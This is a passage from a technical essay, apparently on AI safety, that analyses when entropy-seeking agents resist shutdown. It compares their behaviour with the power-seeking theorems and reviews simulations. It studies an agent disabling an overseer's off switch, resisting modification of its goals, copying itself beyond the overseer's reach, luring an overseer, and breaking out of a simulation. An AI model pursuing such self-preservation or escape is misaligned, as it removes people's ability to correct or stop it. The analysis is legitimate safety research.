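| 0.99 | 100 | about 1 in 10⁶⁰ | more than 99.999% |

At γ = 0.5 the agent already avoids its own off action, because an immediate, certain shutdown matters even to a short-sighted agent. But it treats the overseer's switch almost as a random agent would, because the switch's 10% risk per step only adds up over more steps than the agent gives much weight to.

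These horizons are measured in steps, so an agent that makes 100 decisions per second at γ = 0.99 looks about one second ahead. A shutdown 1,000 steps away lowers its value by only 0.006 nats out of 138.6, which gives it almost no reason to resist yet. Ten steps before the shutdown, the loss is about 125 nats. The agent therefore resists late, and an operator who could make the switch tamper-proof for the last thousand steps would meet little resistance before then.

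Causal entropic forces have a sharper cut-off, since nothing after the horizon τ counts. For example, a walker on a line might move left or right on the toss of a fair coin, with an absorbing off state at position 0 and a horizon of three tosses. From position 1, the first toss ends the walk half the time, and the path entropy is 2 bits. From position 2 it is 2.75 bits. From position 3 or further out it is the full 3 bits, because the walker cannot reach the off state before the last toss. Beyond position 3 there is therefore no entropy gradient and no force, even if the walker is certain to reach the off state eventually.

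Shortening the agent's horizon as a safety measure also limits what the agent can do. A horizon too short to include a shutdown an hour away also excludes any benefit that takes more than an hour to arrive. The measure suits agents whose tasks are much shorter than the time until their next shutdown, but even they would react once the shutdown came within the horizon.

### Whose behaviour generates the paths

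The entropy of an agent's future depends on how the agent will behave. MOP assumes that the agent will follow its own best policy. Wissner-Gross and Freer instead count the paths that result from random thermal kicks. At each moment, the causal entropic force is an average over the possible directions of the first kick, weighted by the diversity of the paths that follow. The force pushes the system toward diverse futures, but the calculation assumes that the system will drift at random in those futures. The two approaches are still related. Kiefer reports a later result that a form of empowerment in which the agent acts only at the first step corresponds to a controlled version of causal entropic forcing.

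The difference matters when a competent agent could survive but a careless one could not. For example, a narrow bridge offers much more path entropy to someone who can walk across it than to someone who staggers at random. To see the effect on shutdown, we can value each state as if the machine would choose evenly among its actions from then on, and then apply MOP's rule to the present choice. This is only an analogue of the physical force, adapted to a machine with discrete choices.

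A machine that can switch itself off and chooses its actions at random survives each step with probability 0.8. If its later choices are assumed to be random, the value of running is ln 5 / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 5.75, compared with 13.86 under the best policy. A machine that uses this lower value to choose its current action switches itself off about once in 700 steps instead of once in a million.

With an overseer, the same change makes the machine more resistant to shutdown. The value of a future with a working switch falls from 12.90 to 11.66, and the probability of disabling the switch rises from 0.66 to 0.84. Under MOP, the machine can wait because it will probably disable the switch later, but a machine that expects to act at random can't count on that, so it has more reason to disable the switch now.

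The three limits in which the causal entropic force vanishes all have counterparts in a machine that someone may turn off:

- The dynamics are the same at every position. An overseer who is equally likely to press the switch wherever the machine goes creates no force, because no position is safer than another.
- The horizon τ shrinks to zero. Every shutdown then lies beyond it.
- The system and its environment are both deterministic. The machine has one path whether it is heading for shutdown or not, and path entropy is zero in either case.

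If Kappen is right that uniform noise produces no force except near absorbing walls, shutdown is one of the few things that could produce a force in a simple system. The walker on the line has the same step probabilities at every position, so the whole gradient comes from the off state. Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation instead assigns zero probability to any path that leaves the permitted region. That would suit a barrier the machine cannot cross, but a machine can be shut down.

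Determinism has less effect on MOP, because the agent's own choices are random. Software usually makes these choices with a pseudorandom generator, and for anyone who knew the generator's starting value, the choices would be predictable and the machine's path entropy would be zero. But MOP uses the probabilities in the agent's policy, so the machine would avoid shutdown as strongly as it would if its choices were truly random.

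### Shutdown followed by a restart

Operators often turn machines off in order to turn them on again. If a restart follows after k steps, the machine with four safe actions loses only the entropy of those steps:

ln 4 × (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, a one-step pause reduces discounted path entropy by 1.39 nats, a ten-step pause by 9.03, and permanent shutdown by 13.86. As the agent becomes more far-sighted and γ approaches 1, the reduction from permanent shutdown grows without limit, but the reduction from a ten-step pause never exceeds 10 ln 4 ≈ 13.86 nats.

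Now let the overseer's switch pause the machine for one step, after which it restarts with the switch still working. An ordinary action keeps the machine running with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a pause worth 0.9V. Its discounted future value is 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 0.9V) = 0.891V, up from 0.81V when shutdown was permanent. The equation becomes

V = ln(4e^(0.891V) + e^(0.9W))

The solution is V ≈ 14.31, and the machine disables the switch with probability 0.16 per step, compared with 0.2 for a random agent. The machine is better off with a working switch than with a disabled one, which is worth 13.86, because disabling the switch uses up its fifth action. If that action remained available afterward but had no effect, the probability would be 0.28, so the machine has a weak incentive to resist pauses once we remove this quirk of the model. With ten-step pauses and the original fifth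 action, the probability is 0.50, most of the way from 0.16 to the 0.66 for permanent shutdown.

The conclusion also depends on whether the machine expects to be restarted. At γ = 0.99, a 10% chance that a one-step pause will become permanent reduces expected discounted path entropy by about 13.7 nats. That is slightly more than the reduction from a pause that is certain to last ten steps, which is about 13.3 nats. For a far-sighted machine, doubt about whether the operator will restart it can matter more than the length of the pause.

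The conclusion also depends on what the machine can do after it restarts, since people often stop a machine in order to change it. Suppose it will come back with eight actions instead of four. At γ = 0.9, its future after a one-step pause is worth 18.71, compared with 13.86 if it keeps running. It would prefer to be shut down, and would accept a pause of up to three steps for the upgrade. At γ = 0.99 it would accept up to 40 steps. If it will instead come back with two actions, its future is worth at most 6.93, and it has reason to resist even an instantaneous change. A reliable restart can therefore make an entropy-seeking agent tolerate interruptions, but corrigibility also requires tolerating corrections that take away some of its abilities, which a reliable restart doesn't ensure.

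### The assumptions side by side

Unless noted, the figures below are for the machine with four ordinary actions under MOP, with γ = 0.9, permanent shutdown and only action entropy counted. "Disables" is the probability per step that the agent disables the overseer's switch. For a random agent, it is 0.2.

| Assumption | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Uses its own off action about once in a million steps; disables with probability 0.66 |
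| The objective counts h nats of extra state entropy per step after shutdown | Prefers running if h is below 1.39 and shutdown if h is above it |
| Only distinct reachable states count, as in empowerment | Has no reason to avoid shutdown if all its actions lead back to the same state |
| Noise counts as much as choice (β = 1) | May trade control for randomness; disables with probability 0.54 |
| Noise counts against a future (β = −1) | Disables with probability 0.74 |
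| No weight on the future (γ = 0) | Treats shutdown like any other action |
| Short horizon (γ = 0.5) | Avoids its own off action but disables with probability 0.21 |
| Long horizon (γ = 0.99) | Disables almost immediately |
| Fixed horizon τ, as in causal entropic forces | Does not react to a shutdown that lies beyond τ |
| Future paths come from random choices | Uses its own off action about once in 700 steps; disables with probability 0.84 |
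| System and environment are both deterministic | No causal entropic force; a MOP agent still avoids shutdown |
| Each press causes a one-step pause | Disables with probability 0.16 |
| Each press causes a ten-step pause | Disables with probability 0.50 |
| Restart with eight actions after a short pause | Prefers shutdown to continuing as it is |
| Restart with two actions | Has reason to resist even an instantaneous change |

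## Comparison with the theorems on instrumental convergence

The calculations so far concern a single objective, path entropy. The better-known worry is that agents with almost any objective would resist being switched off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of this worry in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and that agents maximizing their average reward tend to avoid shutdown. A MOP agent does much the same, but the theorems do not support the entropy argument, and the entropy argument is not a special case of the theorems, although the two agree in simple environments.

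### How the theorems work

Turner and colleagues' running example has eight states and no randomness. From the start, the agent can switch itself off permanently, enter a left-hand room or enter a right-hand room, and it can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance, where the agent spends one step, and two places beyond it. In the left-hand room, the agent can stay at A, but from B it must return to A on the next step. In the right-hand room, it can stay at C or D or move between them.

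A visit distribution lists how often a policy visits each state, with a visit t steps ahead counting as γ^t. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at A and stays there makes 10 discounted visits to A. If it alternates between A and B, it makes about 5.26 visits to A and 4.74 to B. A policy's total reward is the sum, over all states, of the visits to each state times that state's reward. If the reward is 0.2 at A and 0.8 at B, the total is 2 for staying and 4.84 for alternating. An agent has more ways to do well from a state that offers more visit distributions, whatever the rewards turn out to be, and the off state offers only one.

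POWER turns this into a number. Draw a reward function at random, work out how well the best policy would do from state s, and average over all the draws:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

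POWER depends on the distribution from which rewards are drawn. If every reward function drawn rewarded only being off, the off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for statements that don't depend on a particular choice of rewards. They took a reward function and reassigned its values to the states in every possible way, which gives a set of reward functions called an orbit. A statement holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy its opposite.

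For example, a reward function might give a reward of 1 in a single state and nothing elsewhere. Its orbit has eight members, one for each state that could carry the reward. An agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future switches off if the reward is in the off state, and enters a room if the reward is at A, B, C or D. If the reward is at the start or at an entrance, the agent can collect it at most once, which doesn't affect the long-run average, so it has no preference. Four of the eight reward functions therefore favor avoiding shutdown, one favors shutdown, and three favor neither.

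The proof starts with any reward function that makes switching off the best choice, and swaps the rewards of the off state and C. The agent now prefers the right-hand room, where it can stay at C forever and collect the reward it would have received for being off. So every reward function that makes shutdown the best choice has a partner that doesn't, and no two of them share a partner. Shutdown is therefore the best choice for at most half of the reward functions in any orbit. In this example, swapping with A or D gives two more partners, which lowers that limit to a quarter.

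According to Corollary 6.14, the general form of the result, agents maximizing average reward tend not to end up in any one state where they could stay forever. They may still pass through such a state, as when a robot idles for a while in the middle of a room. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so if being off is terminal, an agent that doesn't end up off must never switch off. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with Pac-Man. If the game's rules stay the same but an arbitrary reward function replaces its scoring, the player usually does better by avoiding the ghosts, because thousands of other long-run outcomes are available only to a player who stays alive.

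Their result on keeping options open holds at any discount factor but requires a stricter symmetry, in which the futures that follow one action contain a relabelled copy of the futures that follow another. The right-hand room contains such a copy of the left-hand room, with C and D in place of A and B, and it also lets the agent settle at the second place. Most reward functions therefore favour going right over going left.

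This result doesn't show that most reward functions favour the left-hand room over shutdown, because a discounting agent's return also includes the reward at the entrance it has to pass through. If one state carries a penalty of 1 and the rest have zero reward, switching off is better than the room when the penalty is at the entrance or at A, and worse only when it is in the off state. The general conclusion about shutdown is therefore limited to average reward.

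### POWER and path entropy in the same environment

Turner and colleagues calculated POWER in this environment with each state's reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Once off, the agent receives the same reward at every step, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room, it can settle at the better of two places, where the reward averages 2/3. At A, it can spend only every other step at B, even if B has the higher reward, so as γ approaches 1 its POWER approaches 7/12, halfway between 1/2 and 2/3.

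We can find the highest possible path entropy by counting paths. In the right-hand room the agent has two choices at every step, so the number of paths doubles each time and the highest possible path entropy is ln 2 per step. From A, a path of n steps either stays at A and continues for n − 1 steps, or goes to B and back and continues for n − 2. The number of paths therefore follows the Fibonacci sequence (2, 3, 5, 8, ...), which grows by a factor of about 1.618 per step in the long run.

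| Agent's position | POWER as γ approaches 1 | Paths of ten steps | Highest path entropy per step, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Left-hand room, at A | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 | 144 | ln 1.618 ≈ 0.48 |
| Right-hand room, at C | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 1,024 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The two measures rank the three positions in the same order, but the resulting preferences differ in strength. With rewards drawn as above, going right maximizes average reward for about 47% of reward functions, going left for 29% and switching off for 24%. A MOP agent at γ = 0.9 goes right with probability 0.85, goes left with probability 0.14 and switches off about once in 600 tries.

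The 24% is the share of possible agents that would switch off every time, while the one in 600 is the chance that a single agent with a known objective switches off on one occasion. "Most" in the theorems can therefore mean a modest majority of agents, whereas the entropy-seeking agent almost always avoids shutdown.

### Where the two measures disagree

We can add a room where the agent has only one action, which moves it at random to any of eight places. With independent, identically distributed rewards, its POWER there is 1/2, the same as when it is off, because it can't choose where to go. But the room yields ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats of state entropy per step, three times the action entropy of the right-hand room. If the agent counts state entropy at full weight (β = 1) and has one irrevocable choice between the two rooms at γ = 0.9, the odds are 262,144 to 1 that it picks the random room. Yet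 the right-hand room is better under about 74% of reward functions, because the better of two places usually beats an average over eight. With β = 0, the random room is worth nothing to the entropy-seeking agent, and the disagreement disappears.

The measures can also disagree when there is no noise. MOP counts the earlier machine's four ordinary actions as four options, even though they all lead back to the same state. In the theorems, rewards are assigned to states, so the four actions are equivalent. If a machine has only these actions and nobody can switch it off, it is already in a terminal state by Turner and colleagues' definition and has the same POWER as a machine that is off.

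In the overseer example, the machine ends up in one of two states in the long run, off or running with a disabled switch. Every reward function that favours one state has a partner that favours the other, so reward functions are evenly split on disabling the switch. The theorems therefore imply no tendency either way, although a MOP agent at γ = 0.9 disables the switch with probability 0.66 per step. For most reward functions to favour avoiding shutdown, the running machine would need at least two distinct states in which it could settle.

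Turner and colleagues compared POWER with empowerment but not with path entropy. They objected that empowerment depends only on where the agent could be after a fixed number of steps, so its value can change with whether that number is odd or even, and that it ignores how choices combine along the way. For example, an agent might choose between two places at step one and between two more at step two. It has two possible paths if the first choice fixes the second, and four if the choices are independent. Empowerment is ln 2 at each step in both cases. Path entropy is ln 2 in the first case and ln 4 in the second, so here, like POWER, it assigns more control to an agent whose choices are independent.

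### Options as a means and as an end

The theorems assume a fixed reward for each state, whatever the agent does. MOP's main term, the entropy of the agent's choice, depends on the agent's own policy. An action is worth more the less often the agent takes it, and no fixed reward for being in a state can reproduce that. If only state entropy counted, the objective would be an ordinary reward for state-action pairs, because the environment alone determines how unpredictable each action's outcome is. Even then, it would be one particular reward function, and the theorems cover most members of an orbit, so they do not establish what is optimal under any given one.

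So the theorems don't cover the entropy-seeking agent. The argument about that agent doesn't need them either, because its shutdown avoidance follows from solving its own equation, and the 0.66 figure would stand even if the theorems were refuted. The theorems also don't depend on whether anyone ever builds such an agent.

However, there is a reason the measures often agree. Suppose a reward maximizer receives a random bonus for each available action at every step and sees the bonuses just before it chooses. The bonuses are drawn independently from the standard Gumbel distribution, which economists use in models of choice, shifted to have a mean of zero. The agent's expected value in each state then satisfies MOP's optimal value equation with α = 1 and β = 0, and the agent takes each action with the same probability as a MOP agent would. This entropy-seeking agent therefore behaves exactly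 like a reward maximizer whose rewards change at random at every step. POWER also averages over agents with random rewards, but each agent's reward function stays fixed.

An agent with changing tastes always needs its options because it doesn't know what it will want next, while one with fixed tastes needs them only until it reaches what it wants. If D gives the most reward, the reward maximizer enters the right-hand room, goes to D and stays there forever, so its path has no entropy. The entropy-seeking agent keeps moving between C and D at random.

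A reward maximizer may even pass up options on the way to its goal. Turner and colleagues gave an example in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. One environment that produces these numbers starts with a choice between a camp and a crossroads. At the camp, the agent can stay or move on to the crossroads, where it must enter one of two terminal states. The camp therefore offers three possible final states and the crossroads only two, but an agent that wants one of those two gets there sooner by going straight to the crossroads. An entropy-seeking agent at γ = 0.9 chooses the camp four times out of five because it seeks the extra choices.

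Turner has commented that the theory of causal entropic forces gets the relationship backwards, because intelligent behaviour often leads agents to keep their options open, but keeping options open does not necessarily produce intelligent behaviour. He also thought it plausible that people have evolved rules of thumb that lead them to preserve their power, other things being equal. His objection is to the broad claim that intelligence consists in maximizing path entropy. If he is right, we can't infer that an AI system has keeping its options open as its goal just because it does so, since an agent with a different goal could act the same way. The objection doesn't affect the narrower claim about agents that have path entropy as their goal.

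### Goals that come from training

The theorems weigh every member of an orbit equally, but developers choose rewards deliberately, and an agent may learn a goal that differs from the reward it was trained on. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether the result still holds for trained agents. They assumed that the agent learns a reward function drawn at random from all those under which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. Several reward functions can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

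In a new situation where the agent can't reach any of the training states, training doesn't constrain the rewards of the states ahead, so the swapping argument applies to them. If the agent can keep revisiting n of these states and is far-sighted enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions include non-negative rewards and a complete break between the training states and the new ones. They also assume that the agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the rewards of the other states repeatedly.

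An entropy-seeking agent meets the condition on rewards because entropy is never negative. But the uncertainty about learned goals also applies, since training an agent to maximize path entropy might produce one with a different goal that led to the same behaviour in training. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, most of those other goals would also lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

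*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems beyond optimal agents to any decision procedure that can be redirected toward different outcomes by changing its parameters. As more power is at stake, a larger share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking. This addresses one weakness of the original results, since real systems rarely find optimal policies. There is no corresponding result for entropy-seeking agents, so the earlier calculations still depend on the agent finding a nearly optimal policy.

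Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, started from the opposite case, an agent already known to shut down. They showed that if every nearly optimal policy shuts down within a certain expected number of steps, then after a small enough change to the environment, policies even closer to optimal take at most one more step on average to shut down. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles being off but from which it can return. The result offers little reassurance about an entropy-seeking agent with a permanent off state, because such an agent doesn't willingly shut down even before the environment changes.

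### Objections to the theorems

Philosophers have questioned how much the theorems reveal about real AI systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argued that what happens under most permutations of an agent's values tells us little about how the agent will behave. He imagined an agent in Turner and colleagues' environment that assigns a value of 3 to being off, 2 to each place in the left-hand room and 1 to each place in the right-hand room. This agent switches itself off because it acts on its own values, even though most permutations of them would have it do otherwise. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and Thorstad doubts this of a system that can learn values and has had reasonably good training. He compares this to his own preference for helping an old lady cross the street over robbing her, which he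 doesn't think could easily have been reversed.

This is the most serious objection to using the theorems as predictions, because they contain no model of how agents acquire their values. Krakovna and Kramar's work partly answers it, but assumes that the agent draws its goal at random from the compatible ones, which is close to what Thorstad disputes. The objection does not apply to the entropy argument. Path entropy refers to no particular state, so relabelling the states does not change it, and the conclusion about shutdown concerns the objective the agent has, not others it might have had.

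Thorstad's second challenge is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If that is right, Dreamland is an easy way to neutralize the threat. Anyone who objects that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all equivalent has to give up counting states, which is how the theorems showed that agents avoid shutdown.

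An entropy-seeking agent would enter Dreamland. At γ = 0.9, it prefers a Dreamland with four fully connected states to the right-hand room by 512 to 1, even if those states are as similar as counting 40 sheep and counting 41. The objection therefore applies to the entropy argument, but it offers a possible safeguard more than a refutation. The safeguard is limited because the network would have to offer more path entropy than the world outside, and it would have to run on hardware that someone could switch off. An agent that understood this and could still act on the hardware from inside would have the same reason as before to protect itself. It would also have reason to resist anyone who tried to bring it back out to a less varied life.

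In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also argued that the models assume agents clever enough to overpower humanity but with the psychology of a basic reinforcement learner. He objected that the models assume almost nothing about the designers, who will presumably exercise some judgement, and that they leave out moral understanding and motivation, although current systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. These objections have little force against the narrow claim about entropy-seeking agents, which stipulates a designer who chose path entropy and an agent with no other motive. But they count heavily against the broad claim that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to have this objective.

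*Instrumental divergence* (Gallow 2024) uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis. Gallow found that instrumental rationality favours some kinds of choices over others even when an agent's desires are selected at random. Agents are biased toward leaving less to chance, preserving their desires and, as Thorstad reports, keeping options open. Gallow conceded in an online exchange that he had no idea which bias would outweigh the others in a particular decision.

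Gallow's agents are biased against chance, whereas an entropy-seeking agent with β = 1 is drawn to it, as its preference for the random room shows. Only a negative β gives it the same bias as Gallow's agents. The two kinds of agent are more alike on desire preservation. If someone replaced the entropy-seeking agent's objective with the goal of sitting still at C, its future path entropy would fall to zero, so by its current objective it should resist the change about as strongly as it would resist shutdown.

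*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes that last step for goals in general, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This argument affects the entropy case insofar as it involves resistance to modification. But MOP's equation evaluates all later steps by the present objective, so an agent that plans by it will resist a change that narrows its future, whether or not rationality requires it to.

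The remaining objections concern what it means to serve a goal and what counts as power. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of how an action "promotes" a goal. For path entropy, the formula provides that account, since an action promotes the goal to the extent that it raises the expected discounted sum.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concluded that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he argued that the claim may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its final goals. Path entropy gives every option a number, so we can always rank them, but only after a modeller has fixed α, β and γ and decided which actions and states count as distinct. The random room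 shows how far this ranking can depart from any ordinary idea of power.

Tarsney thought instrumental convergence was more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The calculation for escape attempts gives a similar result, since an entropy-seeking agent is more likely to try to escape than to stay only if its chance of success exceeds a threshold.

### From keeping options to disempowering people

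Neither argument shows that an agent would take power away from people on a large scale. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking agents disempower others. Their proofs involve a single agent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* identifies the step from seeking power to disempowering people as the missing one. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, but many people would find money useful and few rob banks. Power in the formal sense is also compatible with benign goals, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would put itself in a better position to save them.

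An older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes a little closer to dealing with people. As Thorstad reports it, their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent moves resources between them. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it strips out the resources whenever that helps it elsewhere. If it cares about the region only up to some limit c, it still strips the region when the gain exceeds c. Thorstad replied that this restates a familiar problem about trade-offs, and that designers could give a high weight to the region where people live.

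In an entropy-seeking agent, nobody sets such a weight directly. People matter to the agent only through the paths they add or remove, so the value it places on them has a limit, which one can sometimes calculate. Suppose that people contribute one unpredictable choice among four per step and nothing else, and that the agent counts state entropy fully. Removing them lowers its objective by ln 4 per step, so it gains overall if their resources would more than quadruple the number of actions available to it. With β = 0, their unpredictability adds nothing to the objective, and the agent gains by removing them if doing so increases its own actions at all.

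People may also provide actions that the agent would not have without them, through trade or cooperation. Thorstad reports a similar argument by Gallow about agents in general, that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. In MOP, the comparison is between the number of actions available with people in their present position and the number available without them. The objective doesn't determine which is larger. A machine that depended on people for power, repairs and new hardware could have more actions available with them than without them for a long time.

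The threat of shutdown gives the agent a separate but limited motive. In the overseer example, permanent safety from a 10% risk per step is worth about 6.6 nats, slightly less than doubling the number of available actions. Once the agent is safe, its only remaining motive is to find more actions. It can also remove the risk without touching anything else that people control. For example, it could copy itself beyond the overseer's reach and leave everyone's lives otherwise unchanged. It would then have no further reason, under the theorems or the entropy calculations, to act against shutdown. Such an agent would not be corrigible, but it could reach this point without disempowering humanity.

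## Simulations of entropy-seeking agents

The calculations so far describe machines with a few possible actions and no hunger, obstacles or rivals. Several researchers have simulated entropy-seeking agents in more complex environments, where the agents have to find food, evade a predator, balance a pole or walk without falling. None of these researchers set out to test the claim about AI.

Many of these simulations are calculations. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues solved MOP's value equation numerically for every state of their grid worlds, so the behaviour there follows from the formula and the rules of the world, as the 0.66 probability of disabling the switch did. Such simulations can reveal unforeseen consequences, but they are not independent evidence about agents that have to learn. Of the agents Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated, only the walking robot had to learn by trial and error.

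### Four puzzles and a pogo stick

Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the causal entropic force to four mechanical systems. Nothing in these systems can die, because the force gives zero probability to any path that leaves the permitted region. The results are therefore relevant to resources and confinement but not to shutdown.

In the simplest system, the force pushed a particle in a two-dimensional box to the centre, the point farthest from the walls, where random motion has the most room. Under ordinary diffusion, used as the comparison, the particle's average position would also drift to the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it started. Moving away from the walls is the opposite of an escape attempt, but the box has no exit, so the simulation doesn't show what the force would do near one.

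In the second system, a pole hangs from a hinge on a cart, and the force acts only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright, with a sway like that of a person standing still. From upright, the cart can bring the pole to any other angle with little energy. A spinning pole would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which limits its possible angular momenta.

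The other two systems imitate tests of animal intelligence. In the tool-use puzzle, the force acts on a disc too wide to enter a tube. A smaller disc lies outside the tube, and a third sits fixed inside it. The large disc knocked the small one into the tube, which released the third disc so that the large disc could push it around. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments independently maximize path entropy. Each can pull one end of a string by pushing down on a handle, and pulling both ends at once brings a third disc within reach. The two discs lined up, pushed down at the same time and retrieved the third. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that pulling simultaneously produced far more force than pulling alone or at different times.

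Of the 2013 simulations, these two puzzles come closest to resource-gathering. Path entropy counts the movements of every disc in the system, so freeing a trapped disc increases it. But each puzzle has only one object to gain, and nobody loses it. The results therefore can't distinguish an agent that picks up something useful from one that would accumulate without limit. If Kappen is right that the published formula produces no force in these examples, the behaviour must come from how the software estimated path entropy.

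The result closest to the worry about AI is an anecdote from Wissner-Gross's interview with io9. He described an earlier version of the balancing experiment in which an agent on a pogo stick could "break" the simulation by pushing up and down repeatedly in a specific way. He likened this to an advanced AI trying to break out of its confinement. In the interview, he didn't describe the experiment's design, mention a comparison agent, or explain what breaking the simulation meant.

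A less dramatic explanation is that the agent exploits an error in its simulated physics, without any model of a world outside. Software can estimate path entropy by simulating many possible futures. If a fault in the simulator sends the pogo stick off in unpredictable directions, the faulty futures count as extra diversity, and the force pushes toward them. This would still matter to anyone who relied on software to confine such an agent, because the force would favour the faults that widen the range of futures.

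io9 also reported that the same software, called Entropica, had made money trading stocks. That sounds like resource-gathering, but the article doesn't explain how money entered the calculation or what the profits were compared with.

### Food and a predator

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated agents that can die. Their first environment has four rooms of 25 squares each, with small openings between neighbouring rooms and food in one corner of each room. The agent can move in eight directions or stay put. It stores up to 100 units of energy, uses one per step, and dies, entering an absorbing state, when it has none left. In the main run, each step on a food square added 10 units, so the agent had to spend at least a tenth of its time eating to survive. Episodes lasted 50,000 steps. The agent maximized only action entropy, with γ = 0.99.

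The MOP agent stored enough energy for long trips and visited all four rooms. It wandered when it had energy to spare, but with only 5 units left it headed for food and varied its behavior little or not at all. A random walker with the same abilities starved before it had covered much of the space.

A more informative comparison is with a "survival agent", which earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive and, to break ties, a bonus 100,000 times smaller for reaching food. Because this agent would otherwise behave very predictably, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made it act at random 45% of the time. It still lived as long as the MOP agent, but it spent most of its time near one food source, whereas the MOP agent filled up and left.

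This confirms the survival part of the claim for starvation, at least where the modeller has made death an absorbing state. It also shows that the MOP agent doesn't maximize survival, because an agent that maximized only its lifetime would have no reason to leave the food. However, the experiment can't measure how much life the MOP agent gives up for variety, because the design matches the two agents' lifetimes.

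In another run, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the premise that the objective must count entropy in absolute terms. When they replaced action entropy with a measure of how evenly the agent chose among its available actions, the agent died very quickly, as the derivation implied. Survival also depends on assigning no entropy to what follows death. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* disputes this assumption for physical bodies.

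The second grid world adds a predator, a cat. The agent is a mouse with a small home that the cat can't enter, and the only food is outside, in an arena with an obstacle in the middle. A full store of energy lasts the mouse 15 steps. The cat chases the mouse imperfectly. Where both moves are possible, it is about 55 times as likely to step straight toward the mouse as straight away from it. The mouse dies if the cat catches it or if it runs out of energy.

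The mouse often approached the cat and then ran around the obstacle, so that the cat followed and left the food unguarded. It fled from the cat when it had plenty of energy but risked capture to eat when it was running low. The survival agent also circled the obstacle, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise, while the MOP agent used both directions almost equally.

This is the only one of these experiments in which the agent influences something that can kill it. The mouse exploits the cat's predictable behaviour. An agent could use the same kind of strategy on an overseer, though an overseer would be harder to lure. Soares and colleagues' conditions for corrigibility rule out such manipulation. The survival agent also lured the cat, so the behaviour is not unique to entropy-seeking agents. The MOP agent differed in the variety of its routes, which would make it harder for someone guarding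 the food to anticipate.

### A swinging pole and a walking robot

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also simulated a cart and pole, this time with absorbing limits. The agent dies if the cart reaches either end of its track or the pole tilts more than 36° from vertical. It chooses among five forces every 0.02 seconds, and with γ = 0.98 it looks about one second ahead. The MOP agent constantly swung the pole from side to side and used much of the track. The survival agent kept the pole close to upright, the angle farthest from both limits. Its behavior varied little, even when it took enough random actions to match the MOP agent's lifetime.

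The causal entropic force held its pole upright, so it and MOP, two versions of the same idea, produced quite different behaviour on similar machines. The force depends on where random motion could lead, whereas a MOP agent gains nothing from options it never uses. Empowerment-maximizing agents behaved more like the 2013 cart and kept the pole upright. In the four rooms, they alternated between the middle of a room and its food. If "keeping options open" means guarding a position and doing little else, it describes empowerment-maximizing agents better than MOP agents.

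Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also studied a four-legged robot in a physics simulator, a world too complicated to solve exactly. They trained neural networks with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that adds action entropy to ordinary reward, and set that reward to zero. The robot died if its torso dropped too low or rose too high. After three million training steps, it could stay on its feet and walk around, and it sometimes jumped or spun. Robots trained to survive, with matched lifetimes, travelled much less and spent long periods hardly moving.

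In a second experiment, the robot started with 200 units of energy, half its maximum, and could refill at a food source. The MOP robots went directly to the food, reaching it faster than the survival robots, and afterwards made varied trips away from it. The comparison excludes one of the five survival robots, which often failed to find the food. This is the best evidence that survival and refuelling don't require an exactly optimal policy.

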